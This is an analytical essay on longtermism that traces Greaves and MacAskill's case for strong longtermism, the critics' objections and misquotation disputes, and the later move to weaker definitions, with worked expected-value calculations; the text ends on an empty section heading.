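# How longtermists answered their critics: weaker definitions, present-day arguments and organisational reform

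## What longtermists claimed and what critics objected to

Longtermism is the view that protecting the interests of future generations should be one key moral priority among others. The Scottish philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017. MacAskill (2019) recalls in *‘Longtermism’* that the usual label until then was something like "people interested in x-risk reduction", which he found cumbersome. Strong longtermism is the bolder view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions. Since about 2020, both forms have drawn criticism from philosophers, journalists and at least one former supporter. Longtermists have since changed much of how they argue, and sometimes what they claim.

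### Effective altruism and existential risk

Longtermism arose within effective altruism, a movement that aims to use evidence and reason to determine how individuals can best help the world (Steele, 2022, *'Longtermism'*). Its early members concentrated on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary, a sharp critic of the movement, describes how a prominent group of them, many at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned towards threats to the survival of civilisation. Nick Bostrom, who founded the institute, had introduced the term "existential risk" for such threats.

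An existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent worldwide tyranny would also qualify. A war that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. Longtermists usually rank engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence with the wrong values as the most likely sources. Someone who thinks extinction is likely this century may want to prevent it for the sake of people already alive, without caring much about the distant future. This was one of MacAskill's reasons for wanting a separate word for longtermism.

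### The basic argument

*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a defence written for newcomers, sets out the three premises of the argument for longtermism: future people have moral worth, there could be very many of them, and what we do today can affect how well their lives go.

Bostrom (2003) gave an early version in *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses more than ten trillion potential people, even counting only biological humans. He concluded that safety should come before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Bostrom addressed this conclusion to utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being. He also considered the view that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. On that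 view, if nobody alive today lives to enjoy the settled galaxy, each of six billion people would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, and preventing it becomes "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

Ten years later, in his Rutgers University doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argued from somewhat broader assumptions that what matters most, in expectation, is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. Toby Ord, who had founded effective altruism with MacAskill, brought the case to general readers in *The Precipice* (2020). He argued that humanity has reached a uniquely important moment because the powers that brought its progress now also allow it to destroy itself.

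The most detailed statement is *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019) by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists it with MacAskill's later book as the canonical defence. The paper's central example is Shivani, a donor who wants only to spend $10,000 in whatever way most improves the world.

Greaves and MacAskill restate the first premise as the claim that a benefit counts equally whenever it arrives. If Shivani discounted future well-being by even 1% a year, well over half of the discounted well-being in an endless future would fall within the next century, and the argument would fail at its first step.

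For the second premise they suppose a 1% chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years (ten million centuries) from now, with ten billion people in each century:

$$0.01 \times 10^{7} \times 10^{10} = 10^{15}$$

That is a quadrillion expected people, about 100,000 for each person alive today. The revised version, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), considers a wider range of futures. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come. If digital minds fill the Milky Way, the figure is 10<sup>45</sup>. An expected value weights each possibility by its probability, so the largest futures dominate the sum even when they are very unlikely. A 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the galaxy adds 10<sup>32</sup> people. Allowing for a 50% chance that there will be no future people at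 all only halves the total.

The third premise holds only if some events have lasting effects. Extinction is one because it is permanent, and the early design of a superintelligent machine might be another. Thornley's *Summary* of the 2021 version takes 10<sup>24</sup> as the lowest reasonable estimate of the expected future population and compares three ways of spending money.

| Use of the money | Assumed cost and effect | Expected lives per $100 |
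|---|---|---|
| Insecticide-treated bednets against malaria | About $4,000 for each life saved | 0.025 |
| Detecting the remaining asteroids wider than 10 km | $1.2 billion lowers the risk of extinction within a century by 1 in 300 billion | About 300,000 |
| Strengthening healthcare systems against pandemics | $250 billion lowers the same risk by about 1 in 2.2 million | About 200 million |

The figures for asteroids and pandemics are proportional to the population estimate. With the 2019 paper's estimate of a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) people, pandemic prevention yields about 0.18 lives per $100, seven times the figure for bednets, while asteroid detection yields far less than bednets. With 10<sup>14</sup> people, pandemic prevention yields 0.018, slightly less than bednets. The enormous margins in the table therefore come from futures in which humanity spreads through space or creates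 digital minds. The calculation also leaves out the people alive today whom better healthcare would protect, a benefit on which other longtermists later built a case.

The longtermist argument depends heavily on two further assumptions, that expected value is the right guide even when the probabilities are minute and that an additional happy life makes the world better. Many philosophers reject the second, holding that we should make people happy but have no moral reason to create more happy people. Greaves and MacAskill respond that someone who holds this view should still want to steer superintelligent machines away from a future full of bad lives.

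### The main criticisms

Five objections recur.

- Longtermism neglects people alive now. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review of MacAskill's book, puts this as a matter of budgets: money and talent are limited, so whatever goes to the far future means sacrifices in the present.
- The conclusion rests on tiny probabilities of vast outcomes. A follower of the argument might spend $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe when the same money would almost certainly help many people today.
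- Nobody can foresee what an action will do in a thousand years. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and it threatens the claim that we can improve the far future on purpose.
- Longtermist philanthropy gives rich donors undemocratic influence. Crary points out that tax exemptions let private foundations direct sums that voters could otherwise have controlled, with little public accountability.
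- Longtermists are politically blind. On Crary's account they add up well-being from a detached standpoint, and so they miss the unjust institutions that produce present suffering and raise the very risks they fear.

Only two of these objections bear directly on Greaves and MacAskill's argument. The cluelessness objection challenges the third premise, and the objection about tiny probabilities challenges the use of expected value to get from the premises to the conclusion. The charge of neglect concerns the resulting ranking, and its strength depends on how much a longtermist would divert from present causes. The complaints about influence and political blindness concern a movement, its money and its method, so they could be correct even if every premise were true. Crary says her case applies to both weak and strong longtermism.

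Crary, crediting the philosopher Émile Torres, makes the graver charge that if preventing extinction is worth trillions of lives, it could seem to justify almost any means, including the deaths of millions. She adds that not all longtermists contemplate such means, but she finds few safeguards in the reasoning of the longtermists who oppose them.

### The dispute from 2019 to 2025

Greaves and MacAskill issued their working paper in September 2019, and by the end of 2020 bloggers and members of the effective altruist movement were publishing objections to it. Torres, who had defended the general idea in a book a few years earlier, brought the criticism to a wider public with *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs in July 2021 and *Against longtermism* in Aeon that October. In the second essay, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous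 secular belief system in the world today". In November 2021 MacAskill announced that his coming book would define longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, and that he would keep the phrase "*the* key moral priority" for strong longtermism.

*What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 and became a best-seller, and Elon Musk endorsed it. Three months later FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive was among the movement's largest funders, declared bankruptcy, and the publicity turned hostile. From 2023 several funders and AI safety groups stopped describing their work as longtermist.

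Academic work continued under the old name, and philosophers were still defending both modest and strong versions of longtermism eight years after MacAskill coined the word. Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, with contributions from supporters and critics, on 2 September 2025. Its editors, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), define longtermism modestly, as roughly the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. But the first argument in the volume is "The Case for Strong Longtermism".

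### Answers, concessions and retreats

Some longtermists replied that critics had quoted them out of context. Others promoted the weaker thesis, or argued for reducing catastrophic risk by appealing to the interests of people alive today. A smaller number kept the strong thesis but tried to limit what it demands. Organisations also changed their vocabulary and, after FTX collapsed, some of their rules.

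Longtermists can answer a criticism by showing that one of its premises is false of their view, or concede it by giving up the claim that the critic attacked. Either reply can be honest and improve a position, but a concession leaves the critic right about the original claim. Haydn Belfield did both in *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, when he discussed an earlier short book by Torres. He conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but answered that newer formulations, above all Ord's, do not face the same challenges.

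Critics sometimes suspect longtermists of a third manoeuvre, the motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one afterwards. Crary observes that MacAskill defends the weaker doctrine in books for the public and the stronger one in scholarly papers, which gives some reason for the suspicion. This does not prove the charge, since a philosopher may openly hold both theses and argue for each where it suits the audience. The suspicion is warranted if longtermists who retreat to the modest claim then choose priorities and spend money in ways that only the bold claim could justify.

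## The reply that critics misquote longtermist texts

Longtermists' first reply to their critics in 2021 was that the critics had misrepresented their writings. Much of the criticism relied on short quotations from Bostrom, Beckstead, and Greaves and MacAskill, so readers can check the complaint against the originals. If a critic cut words that change the meaning, the complaint is justified and the objection doesn't apply to what the author wrote. The complaint is weaker when the critic accurately quotes a claim that the author made conditionally, because defenders must then show that longtermists can reject the condition. If the author has since withdrawn the claim, the critic was still right about the original text.

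### Two replies to Torres

Belfield replied first, to Torres's short book. He mostly did not address the quotations and relied on the newer versions of longtermism. Torres had objected to treating a cut in risk from 0.001% to 0.0001% as morally equivalent to saving thousands of people alive today. Belfield answered that longtermists don't need to rely on such small numbers. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thought that good policies, such as robust arms control, could reduce existential risk by 1–10%. This reply replaces the premise Torres objected to with a different one, and Belfield gives no calculation for the 1–10% figure.

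Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, answered Torres's two magazine essays later that year in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. She made the more serious charge that Torres had quoted selectively. Torres replied in January 2022 with *A Harmful Idea*, which reproduced roughly the first half of Balwit's essay and answered it paragraph by paragraph.

Balwit also complained that Torres treated statements from academic philosophy as direct advice on action or policy. That complaint fits badly with Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper on strong longtermism. They wrote that their views were of the utmost importance and that adopting them would change much of what society prioritises. They added that a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety research might do more good in AI safety.

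### "Priority number one, two, three and four"

The clearest misquotation is of Bostrom's 2003 essay on astronomical waste. After arguing that safety should come before speed, Bostrom writes that "priority number one, two, three and four should consequently be to reduce existential risk". Torres quoted this without the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians".

Bostrom next turns to utilitarians who care mainly about people who exist or will come to exist, and for whom extinction may be only one great disaster among others. He thinks we should give at least a 1% chance to the possibility that some people alive today will live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxy, and they might gain billions of years of life. Someone who cares about those people should want technology to advance quickly, and would have to weigh the risk that they die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe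 kills them. A total utilitarian, by contrast, should always choose safety over speed. Without the missing phrase, Bostrom seems to recommend that everyone put safety first, although a few lines later he denies that this ranking holds for the other kind of utilitarian.

The essay is still open to criticism after the phrase is restored. Bostrom also writes that utilitarians "are not the only ones who should strongly oppose astronomical waste". He argues that any view that adds up welfare across people and does not discount the future will count delay as an enormous loss. For mixed views with non-utilitarian elements, he says the practical conclusion could go either way.

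Torres replied that the criticism was of the view Bostrom articulates, whether or not he holds it, and that the philosopher Peter Singer discusses "Bostrom's view" in the same way. This answers Balwit's point that Bostrom is not a consequentialist, since an argument can be dangerous even if its author does not accept it. It does not excuse cutting the reference to utilitarians from the quotation, because those words name the view in question. Later in the same reply, Torres repeats the phrase "priority one, two, three, and four", again without mentioning utilitarians.

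Sympathetic readers have also interpreted the line broadly. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper on the website of the research group Forethought, restores the condition, wording it as "for risk-neutral totalist utilitarians". But it still credits Bostrom with suggesting that strong longtermists should focus solely on existential risk.

Balwit's second example is less clear-cut. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom calls a catastrophe from which civilisation could recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres took this as evidence of indifference to such catastrophes. Balwit points out that Torres omitted the next sentence, where Bostrom compares a collapse of civilisation with an existential catastrophe and says that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres answered that this phrase has almost no influence on Bostrom's thought, and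 cited his warning that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". The omission misrepresents Bostrom's attitude but not his priorities, since someone can find both outcomes unimaginably bad and still spend every available dollar on preventing the worse one.

Balwit is more persuasive about transhumanism, the project of transforming human beings through technology. To show that longtermists regard this transformation as part of humanity's potential, Torres quoted Bostrom's warning against "permanent foreclosure of any possibility of this kind of transformative change" and Ord's against "forever preserving humanity as it is now". Both want to keep the option open, but neither says that humanity must take it. Torres's reply ends before this example. In it, Torres does describe a peaceful world of small green communities that gives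 up dangerous technology, and claims that longtermists would have to call this an existential catastrophe. Belfield had already answered that on Ord's definition they would not, if humanity chose such a life after long reflection. He did not dispute Torres's reading of Bostrom's older definition.

One of Balwit's complaints fails. Torres quoted the mathematician Olle Häggström's worry that Bostrom's reasoning could be used to justify an atrocity such as a nuclear attack on Germany. Balwit objects that Torres made Häggström seem to reject longtermism by showing only his criticism. But she also quotes Torres's remark that Häggström "tends otherwise to speak favourably of longtermism", so Torres did tell readers of the Aeon essay that Häggström generally supported it.

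### Saving lives in rich and poor countries

Balwit called Torres's treatment of Beckstead "particularly egregious". In his 2013 dissertation, Beckstead found it plausible that, other things equal, saving a life in a rich country matters more than saving one in a poor country, because of the effect on later generations. As Balwit explained it, the person in the rich country might be better placed to prevent a future catastrophe or invent an important technology. Torres quoted three sentences of this in Current Affairs and claimed they could be used to show that longtermism supports white supremacy.

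By Balwit's own account, Torres kept the condition "all else being equal" in the quotation. Balwit adds that Beckstead gives all lives the same intrinsic value, that the rest of the 198-page thesis concerns the long-run future, and that Beckstead gave to global poverty charities while living on a graduate student's income. The point about intrinsic value could prevent a misreading, but Torres denies ever having accused Beckstead of valuing the rich more for their own sake. The length of the thesis and Beckstead's generosity do not change what the three sentences mean.

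Torres adds that the claim follows from Beckstead's main argument and so is not a stray remark. Balwit's best answer is that other things are not equal, because the same donation saves more lives in poor countries. If saving a life in a rich country cost 100 times as much, a donor would have reason to prefer it only if the later effects made it more than 100 times as valuable. Beckstead's comparison of two lives leaves open whether they do, and Balwit is right that it does not settle where to give, but it does rank the two lives. A critic who quotes this conditional claim because they think a sound theory would never produce such a ranking has quoted it fairly. The charge of white supremacy is a further inference that needs its own argument.

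### Ignoring the first hundred or thousand years

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill defined the very long-run future as everything after a surprisingly distant date, "say, 100 or even 1000 years" from now. They wrote that, when judging an action, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" what happens before that date, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

Vaden Masrani, a blogger and critic of effective altruists' use of expected value, reproduced this passage in full in late 2020, but his interpretation goes well beyond the text. He wrote that strong longtermism makes the far future "the only thing we should think about". He said it lets us disregard the suffering of people alive today, and even add to it, as long as we believe we are not raising existential risk. Because the present keeps moving forward, he argued, there will always be another thousand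 years to ignore.

A formula in the 2019 paper shows what the authors meant. They compare two actions by dividing the future, of total length *T*, into a short run of length *t* and a long run that fills the rest. If the actions differ in value by an average of Δ*S* per year in the short run and Δ*L* per year in the long run, the total difference is

$$t\,\Delta S + (T-t)\,\Delta L$$

The paper's 1% chance of a billion more years gives ten million expected years, 100,000 times the length of a 100-year short run. A long-run difference can therefore outweigh a short-run difference almost 100,000 times as large per year, which is why the authors thought one could usually begin with the far future. But if two actions affect the far future equally, Δ*L* is zero and the short-run term decides between them. Masrani's supposed licence to cause suffering applies to exactly these cases, where the formula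 counts suffering against an action.

Masrani is on firmer ground about neglect. He quotes the paper's example of Shivani, who has $10,000 to give. At $3,500 per life, she could save about three people by funding protection against malaria. Alternatively, suppose that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.001%. With a quadrillion future people, her share of that spending would save, in expectation,

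$$10^{-5} \times 10^{15} \times \frac{10^{4}}{10^{9}} = 10^{5}$$

or 100,000 lives. No realistic improvement in malaria prevention could close this gap. Masrani objects that the malaria figure comes from careful measurement, while the authors simply assumed the figure for AI. That criticism would be just as strong if the sentence about ignoring short-run effects had never appeared.

The 2019 paper also gives some support to the fear of harm, though not in the sentence Masrani singled out. To defend the deontic version of strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill argue that very high stakes tend to outweigh ordinary moral constraints and personal prerogatives. Their examples are mild: living more frugally, changing career, giving money to a different cause. They focus on prerogatives, which let people favour their own projects, but say in a footnote that similar considerations apply to constraints,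 which include the rules against harming people.

Greaves and MacAskill marked the 2019 text "Work in Progress", and their 2021 account of the thesis no longer includes the sentence about ignoring effects. In that version they deny that near-future benefits are small in any absolute sense. Their central comparison also covers only far-future benefits attainable "without net near-future harm". This restriction partly addresses Masrani's fear, although they treat it as a harmless step in a proof, not as a moral rule. It also excludes only net harm, so an option that hurt some people but helped others more would pass.

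The authors kept their method when they revised the paper. In 2021 they write that, where their thesis holds, one can find the near-best options "by focussing in the first instance only on far-future effects". The corresponding word in 2019 was "primarily". They also kept the priority given to the far future. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, quote a 2023 version in which impact on the far future is still "the most important feature of our actions today", and the Oxford volume of 2025 prints the paper under its original title. Masrani therefore fairly quoted a remark that the authors later dropped. They withdrew the word "ignore" and the suggestion of a thousand years, but kept the ranking that had led him to object.

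### Mass surveillance

The dispute about Bostrom and surveillance is mainly about what can be inferred from his "vulnerable world hypothesis". *Nick Bostrom an introduction draft*, a guide to his work, summarises the hypothesis as the idea that innovation by trial and error creates increasingly catastrophic risks, and that humanity can already destroy civilisation but has no reliable way to avoid doing so. Bostrom explored extensive and intrusive monitoring as a way to stop people from misusing advanced technology.

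Torres describes this discussion in one passage of the reply as Bostrom's "apparent endorsement" of global surveillance, and in another as an argument that we should "seriously consider" it. The second description is weaker, since someone can seriously consider a policy and reject it. Even if Bostrom had endorsed surveillance outright, other longtermists would not have to agree with him.

Belfield replied that Bostrom was mistaken about the source of the danger. He argued that existential risks have so far come mostly from state militaries and large companies, and he expected the same of new biotechnology and advanced AI. The benefits of watching every individual would therefore be too small to outweigh the drawbacks. Balwit cut her section on surveillance to save space, but her essay contains part of an answer. Her example of an existential catastrophe short of extinction is a worldwide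 totalitarian regime whose surveillance is so effective that nobody can ever escape it. A longtermist who fears that outcome has a strong reason to distrust the surveillance systems that would make it possible.

Longtermism alone does not imply support for mass surveillance. One would also have to believe that individuals or small groups will gain the power to destroy civilisation, that nothing milder would stop them, and that the surveillance is unlikely to end in permanent tyranny. But if all this were true, a longtermist who simply maximised expected value would have to accept the policy. Belfield raises the extreme case in which anyone with a microwave oven could have a nuclear weapon. He responds as he does to the charge that longtermists would commit mass murder to prevent extinction, by arguing that all consequentialists face such dilemmas, that some other moral views lead to the same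 choice, and that longtermists need not be utilitarians. He thereby concedes the point about longtermists who are consequentialists.

### Does longtermism require total utilitarianism?

Total utilitarianism combines two claims. The first, called the total view, is that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so adding happy people improves it. The second is that we ought always to bring about the best outcome. According to both forum replies, one can be a longtermist without being a total utilitarian.

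There is good evidence for the longtermists' reply. Balwit says that she is not a utilitarian and that longtermists include deontologists, who believe in duties that do not derive from good consequences. Belfield points to Ord's arguments from conservatism, virtue and obligations to the past. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill assumed total utilitarianism mainly "for elegance of exposition" and then tested alternatives. One of these gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Greaves and MacAskill argue that this need not favour the poorest people alive today, because some future people may be worse off still and only an extreme weighting would outweigh the larger number of future people.

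Greaves and MacAskill have a harder time with the view that small benefits to many people cannot outweigh a large benefit to one. Suppose we can either save Alice's life for certain or hold a lottery that will save one of a million other people. Some philosophers judge such choices by each person's prospects. They would save Alice, because everyone else gains only a one-in-a-million chance of survival. Longtermist projects resemble the lottery, since they typically give each of an enormous number of possible people a very small chance of a significant benefit. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this view tends to favour projects that help people now. They reply that it concerns what we ought to do and leaves open which outcome is better. On this reply, the view threatens the deontic version of strong longtermism but not the axiological one. They return to the objection in their section on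 the deontic version, as one form of the line of resistance they find most plausible.

A longtermist need not be a total utilitarian, but this does not answer Torres's main objection. Torres imagines that Joey hides a bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years, while Suzy creates a technology that will prevent a million people from being born at that time. If the lost well-being is the same, a total utilitarian must regard the two losses as equally bad. Torres finds this absurd, because only Joey's victims ever exist. Torres is objecting to the idea that we lose something when happy people are never born, and one can hold that idea without being a utilitarian.

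Balwit herself writes that if everyone alive became sterile, there would be "some additional badness" because nobody would be around to experience the good things in life. Torres flatly denies this. Neither can settle the disagreement by pointing out who is or is not a utilitarian.

A reader who commented under Balwit's essay argued much the same: most longtermists who try to prevent extinction do so for the sake of people who would otherwise never live, so they still have to face the objection that saving a life matters more than creating one. Another commenter suggested two ways to be a longtermist without accepting the total view. One is to care about the welfare of future people whom we expect to exist whatever we do. This gives a reason to improve the future but not to prevent extinction. The other is to be unsure which moral theory is correct but act on the total view because so much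 is at stake if it is true. People who do this still rely on the total view to decide what to do, even if they doubt it.

### What leading longtermists believe and fund

Torres also replies, more broadly, that the longtermism that matters is the version influential people hold and fund. Torres names Bostrom, Ord, Greaves and MacAskill as the targets. Torres also cites Joseph Carlsmith, who told an effective altruism conference that the case for the long-term future is simplest for hedonistic total utilitarians, who measure well-being by pleasure and pain. As evidence of influence, Torres points to the $46.1 billion committed to effective altruist causes and to longtermism's effect on Elon Musk.

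This is a reasonable response to the claim that longtermism does not depend on total utilitarianism. If a movement's best-known argument starts from total utilitarianism, critics may attack that premise, even though arguments with more moderate premises reach a similar conclusion. But the response does not justify shortening the Bostrom quotation, because the shortened version misstates his sentence whether or not longtermists are total utilitarians.

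The sums show less than Torres suggests. The $46.1 billion was for effective altruism as a whole. Balwit estimated that philanthropists engaged with longtermist ideas had committed about $20 billion, and that actual spending on longtermist causes was roughly $200 million a year. Torres also says that effective altruists are moving from global poverty towards longtermism, but qualifies this with "so far as I know". The totals don't show donors' reasons either, since a total utilitarian and someone concerned only with people alive now might both fund pandemic prevention. Evidence of their reasons would have to come from projects that only one of them would fund.

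## From strong to weak longtermism: how the definition changed

Greaves and MacAskill rewrote their central thesis when they revised their paper in 2021, and in 2022 MacAskill published a book supporting a weaker one. Writers have called all of these views "longtermism", so a critic and a defender can each quote a definition correctly and still be discussing different claims. The table gives the main versions in order. "Judged beforehand" translates Greaves and MacAskill's *ex ante* and means judged on the evidence available when choosing.

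| Date | Version | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Axiological strong longtermism | In a wide class of decisions, the best option, judged beforehand, belongs to a fairly small set of options whose effects on the very long-run future are best. |
| September 2019 | Deontic strong longtermism | In a wide class of decisions, the option we ought to choose belongs to that small set. |
| June 2021 | Axiological strong longtermism | In the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. |
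| June 2021 | Deontic strong longtermism | In those decisions, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. |
| 2022 | Strong longtermism, in MacAskill's short form | The interests of future generations should be *the* key moral priority of our time. |
| 2022 | Longtermism, in MacAskill's short form | The interests of future generations should be *a* key moral priority of our time. |

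### The 2019 thesis and its revision

If Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 thesis is right, a donor with a hundred ways to spend her money can rank them by their effects on the very long-run future and expect to find the best option among the top few. Near-term effects matter only when she chooses among those few.

The best option can satisfy this wording even if nearly all of its value lies in the next few decades. For example, distributing bednets might happen to be the best thing a donor could do both for people alive today and for the far future. It would then belong to the small set of options with the best long-run effects, as the thesis requires, even if it did little good after those decades. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill excluded such cases by adding that the near-best options do much more good in the far future than in the near future.

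They also narrowed the range of decisions the thesis covers. In 2019 they thought it probably held well beyond unrestricted philanthropy. Their example was Sophie, a grantmaker who compares two programmes that treat children for parasitic worms. One treats more children per dollar, but the other might be the better choice because it operates in a country with faster economic growth, where its benefits might compound for longer. They admitted that this example covers decades rather than millennia.

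The 2021 version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" needs the thesis to hold in only three situations: a society deciding how to spend money that could go to any cause, an individual doing the same, and an individual choosing a career. It says that far-future effects may also matter most in other decisions, such as whether to have a child, but that this is "far from obvious". The revised thesis covers fewer decisions than the original but makes a stronger claim about each.

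### The benefit ratio

Greaves and MacAskill derive the 2021 thesis from a simpler claim, which they call the benefit ratio. It compares the largest far-future benefit that anyone can achieve without net harm in the near future, *F′*, with the largest achievable near-future benefit, *N\**. The claim is that *F′* is many times larger, or at least *n* times larger for some large number *n*:

$$F' \ge n\,N^{*}$$

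Let *n* be 10 and let the largest near-future benefit be 1 unit. Some harmless option then produces at least 10 units in the far future, so the best option overall is worth at least 10. Any option within 10% of the best is worth at least 9. At most 1 of those 9 units can come from the near future, which leaves at least 8 from the far future. Every near-best option therefore does at least eight times as much good in the far future as in the near future. If we accept options that fall short of the best by a fraction *ε*, the general result is

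$$\text{far-future benefit} \ge \big((1-\varepsilon)\,n-1\big)\,N^{*}$$

The same reasoning shows that a near-best option achieves at least 80% of *F′*. This establishes the other half of the thesis only if no harmful option does better for the far future. Suppose one option produced 100 units of far-future benefit but did 95 units of near-future harm. Its total of 5 would make it worse overall than the harmless option worth 10, but it would be by far the best option for the far future. The best option overall would then not be close to the best for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill therefore remove options that do net near-future harm before they prove that half.

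The benefit ratio is an empirical claim. Greaves and MacAskill use bednets as a rough ceiling on near-future benefits. If there will be only 10<sup>14</sup> future people, bednets do more good per dollar than asteroid detection or stronger healthcare systems, so the case rests on AI safety. They again suppose that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.001%. This assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that the money would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Each $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives, 4,000 times as many as the same money would save through bednets. They acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" behind cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety. The paper's main examples therefore give little reason to accept the benefit ratio to someone who rejects these assumptions and also rejects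 the possibility of a much larger future.

The axiological thesis on its own obliges nobody to do anything. The deontic version also needs the argument from very high stakes.

### Manheim's weaker longtermism

In *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, David Manheim urged longtermists to give up the strong thesis. He thought it implied ignoring near-term costs and, taken to the extreme, could justify almost any atrocity for a tiny reduction in long-term risk. He also rejected the usual economic alternative of discounting the future at a constant rate, which can make a candy bar today worth more than everything that happens to humanity more than 10,000 years from now. His "regular longtermism" gives the near term and the long term roughly equal weight, though he admitted he had no strong justification for that exact balance.

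Manheim named Ord and MacAskill as typical strong longtermists, and both corrected him in the comments. Ord wrote that he was not a proponent of strong longtermism "at all", at least as the earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper defined it. He compared longtermists to environmentalists, who care deeply about the environment without thinking that nothing else matters. MacAskill agreed with the comparison and said his next book would defend only the weaker view.

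MacAskill also reported that Greaves "really doesn't know whether she buys strong longtermism". He explained that, in an article, philosophers argue forcefully for one view and need not convey all their doubts. He had suggested to Greaves that they replace phrases such as "defend strong longtermism" with "explore the case for strong longtermism".

Manheim then edited his post to say that he had made a "weak-man argument", meaning he had attacked a version of the opposing view that its best-known supporters did not hold. He added that several commenters did hold it. One tentatively preferred ten people working on longtermist causes to 10,000 working on near-term ones, ignoring side effects. Another thought effective altruists should keep working on other causes mainly because abandoning them would break implicit promises to the outside world.

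The correction settles what Ord and MacAskill believed in 2021, but Manheim had not misread the paper. Greaves and MacAskill write there that they "will defend" both versions of strong longtermism, and they repeat that the view is of the utmost importance. They also list the weakest points in their case, including their cost-effectiveness figures and their treatment of tiny probabilities. A reader could reasonably conclude that they accepted the thesis with some doubts rather than just exploring it.

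Manheim's proposal also needed clarifying, because there are two ways to give the near and long term equal weight. Suppose project A scores 10 for the long term and 0 for the near term, project B scores 7 for both, and project C scores 0 for the long term and 10 for the near term. Someone who spends half her money on the best project for each term will fund A and C. Someone who averages the two scores will put everything into B, which gets 7, while A and C each get 5. A commenter recalled Ord making this point in a talk. Manheim replied that he meant a limit on value, with the entire future making up no more than half of what we care about.

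This limit greatly changes the comparison with bednets. Suppose the near term consists of the 8 billion people alive today, and the whole future counts for as much as they do. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by 0.001%. The protection this gives the future would be worth 80,000 present lives, or 160,000 in total if the catastrophe would also kill everyone alive today. At $4,000 per life, the same money spent on bednets would save 250,000 people from malaria.

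If the risk from AI is 1% instead of 0.1%, the total for AI safety rises to 1.6 million and easily exceeds the figure for bednets. The calculation no longer includes the number of future people, so the result depends on the size of the risk and how much of it the money removes. Manheim was confident that his view calls for "overwhelmingly more effort" on existential risk than the world now makes. That is plausible if the money would otherwise go to ordinary public spending, but less certain if it would go to the best health charities.

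Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, questioned where the equal weights come from. He argued that if we care about the future in proportion to the numbers at stake, it will matter far more than the present, and no utilitarian calculation will give the two about equal weight. He did not object to people giving a quarter or half of their effort to longtermism, but he thought they should say openly that they also care about other things, without looking for a theory that produces the balance they already wanted. Manheim largely accepted this account of how he had reached his view. His position is therefore a compromise between values, and a strong longtermist can fairly reply that it gives no reason to think the original argument is mistaken.

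### "A key priority" and "the key priority"

MacAskill gave the short definitions in the table in 2022, in a comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, a forum post by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had quoted MacAskill's spring 2020 description of longtermism. MacAskill said it resembled what he now called strong longtermism, which he had since separated from the weaker view. He wrote that his book, *What We Owe the Future*, promotes "the weaker claim". He was more confident of that claim and thought that, in practice, it mostly leads to the same actions as the strong one for now.

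MacAskill did not invent the weaker view in response to critics. The 2019 paper already described a plain "longtermism", on which we should be "particularly concerned" that the long-run future goes well, and stated that its own claim went further. MacAskill later changed which of the two views he presented to the public and how clearly he separated them.

The weak thesis leaves open how many other key priorities there are and how to weigh them against the future. It does not require the benefit ratio, since a priority can be important without being many times more important than the alternatives. It does not require the total view either, since someone can accept it for the sake of people who will exist anyway. The strong version still ranks the future first, but its short form drops the restriction to the most important decisions and does not separate what is best from what we ought to do.

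Writers still use the term "longtermism" differently. In January 2023, a few months after the book appeared, Greaves and Tarsney said they would call strong longtermism "simply longtermism". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which challenges leading arguments about the danger from AI, describes longtermists as claiming that influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority". *Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics shared by humans and AI, still explains strong longtermism with the 2019 sentence about ignoring the first hundred or thousand years, although Greaves and MacAskill had removed it five years earlier.

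### A government with three possible budgets

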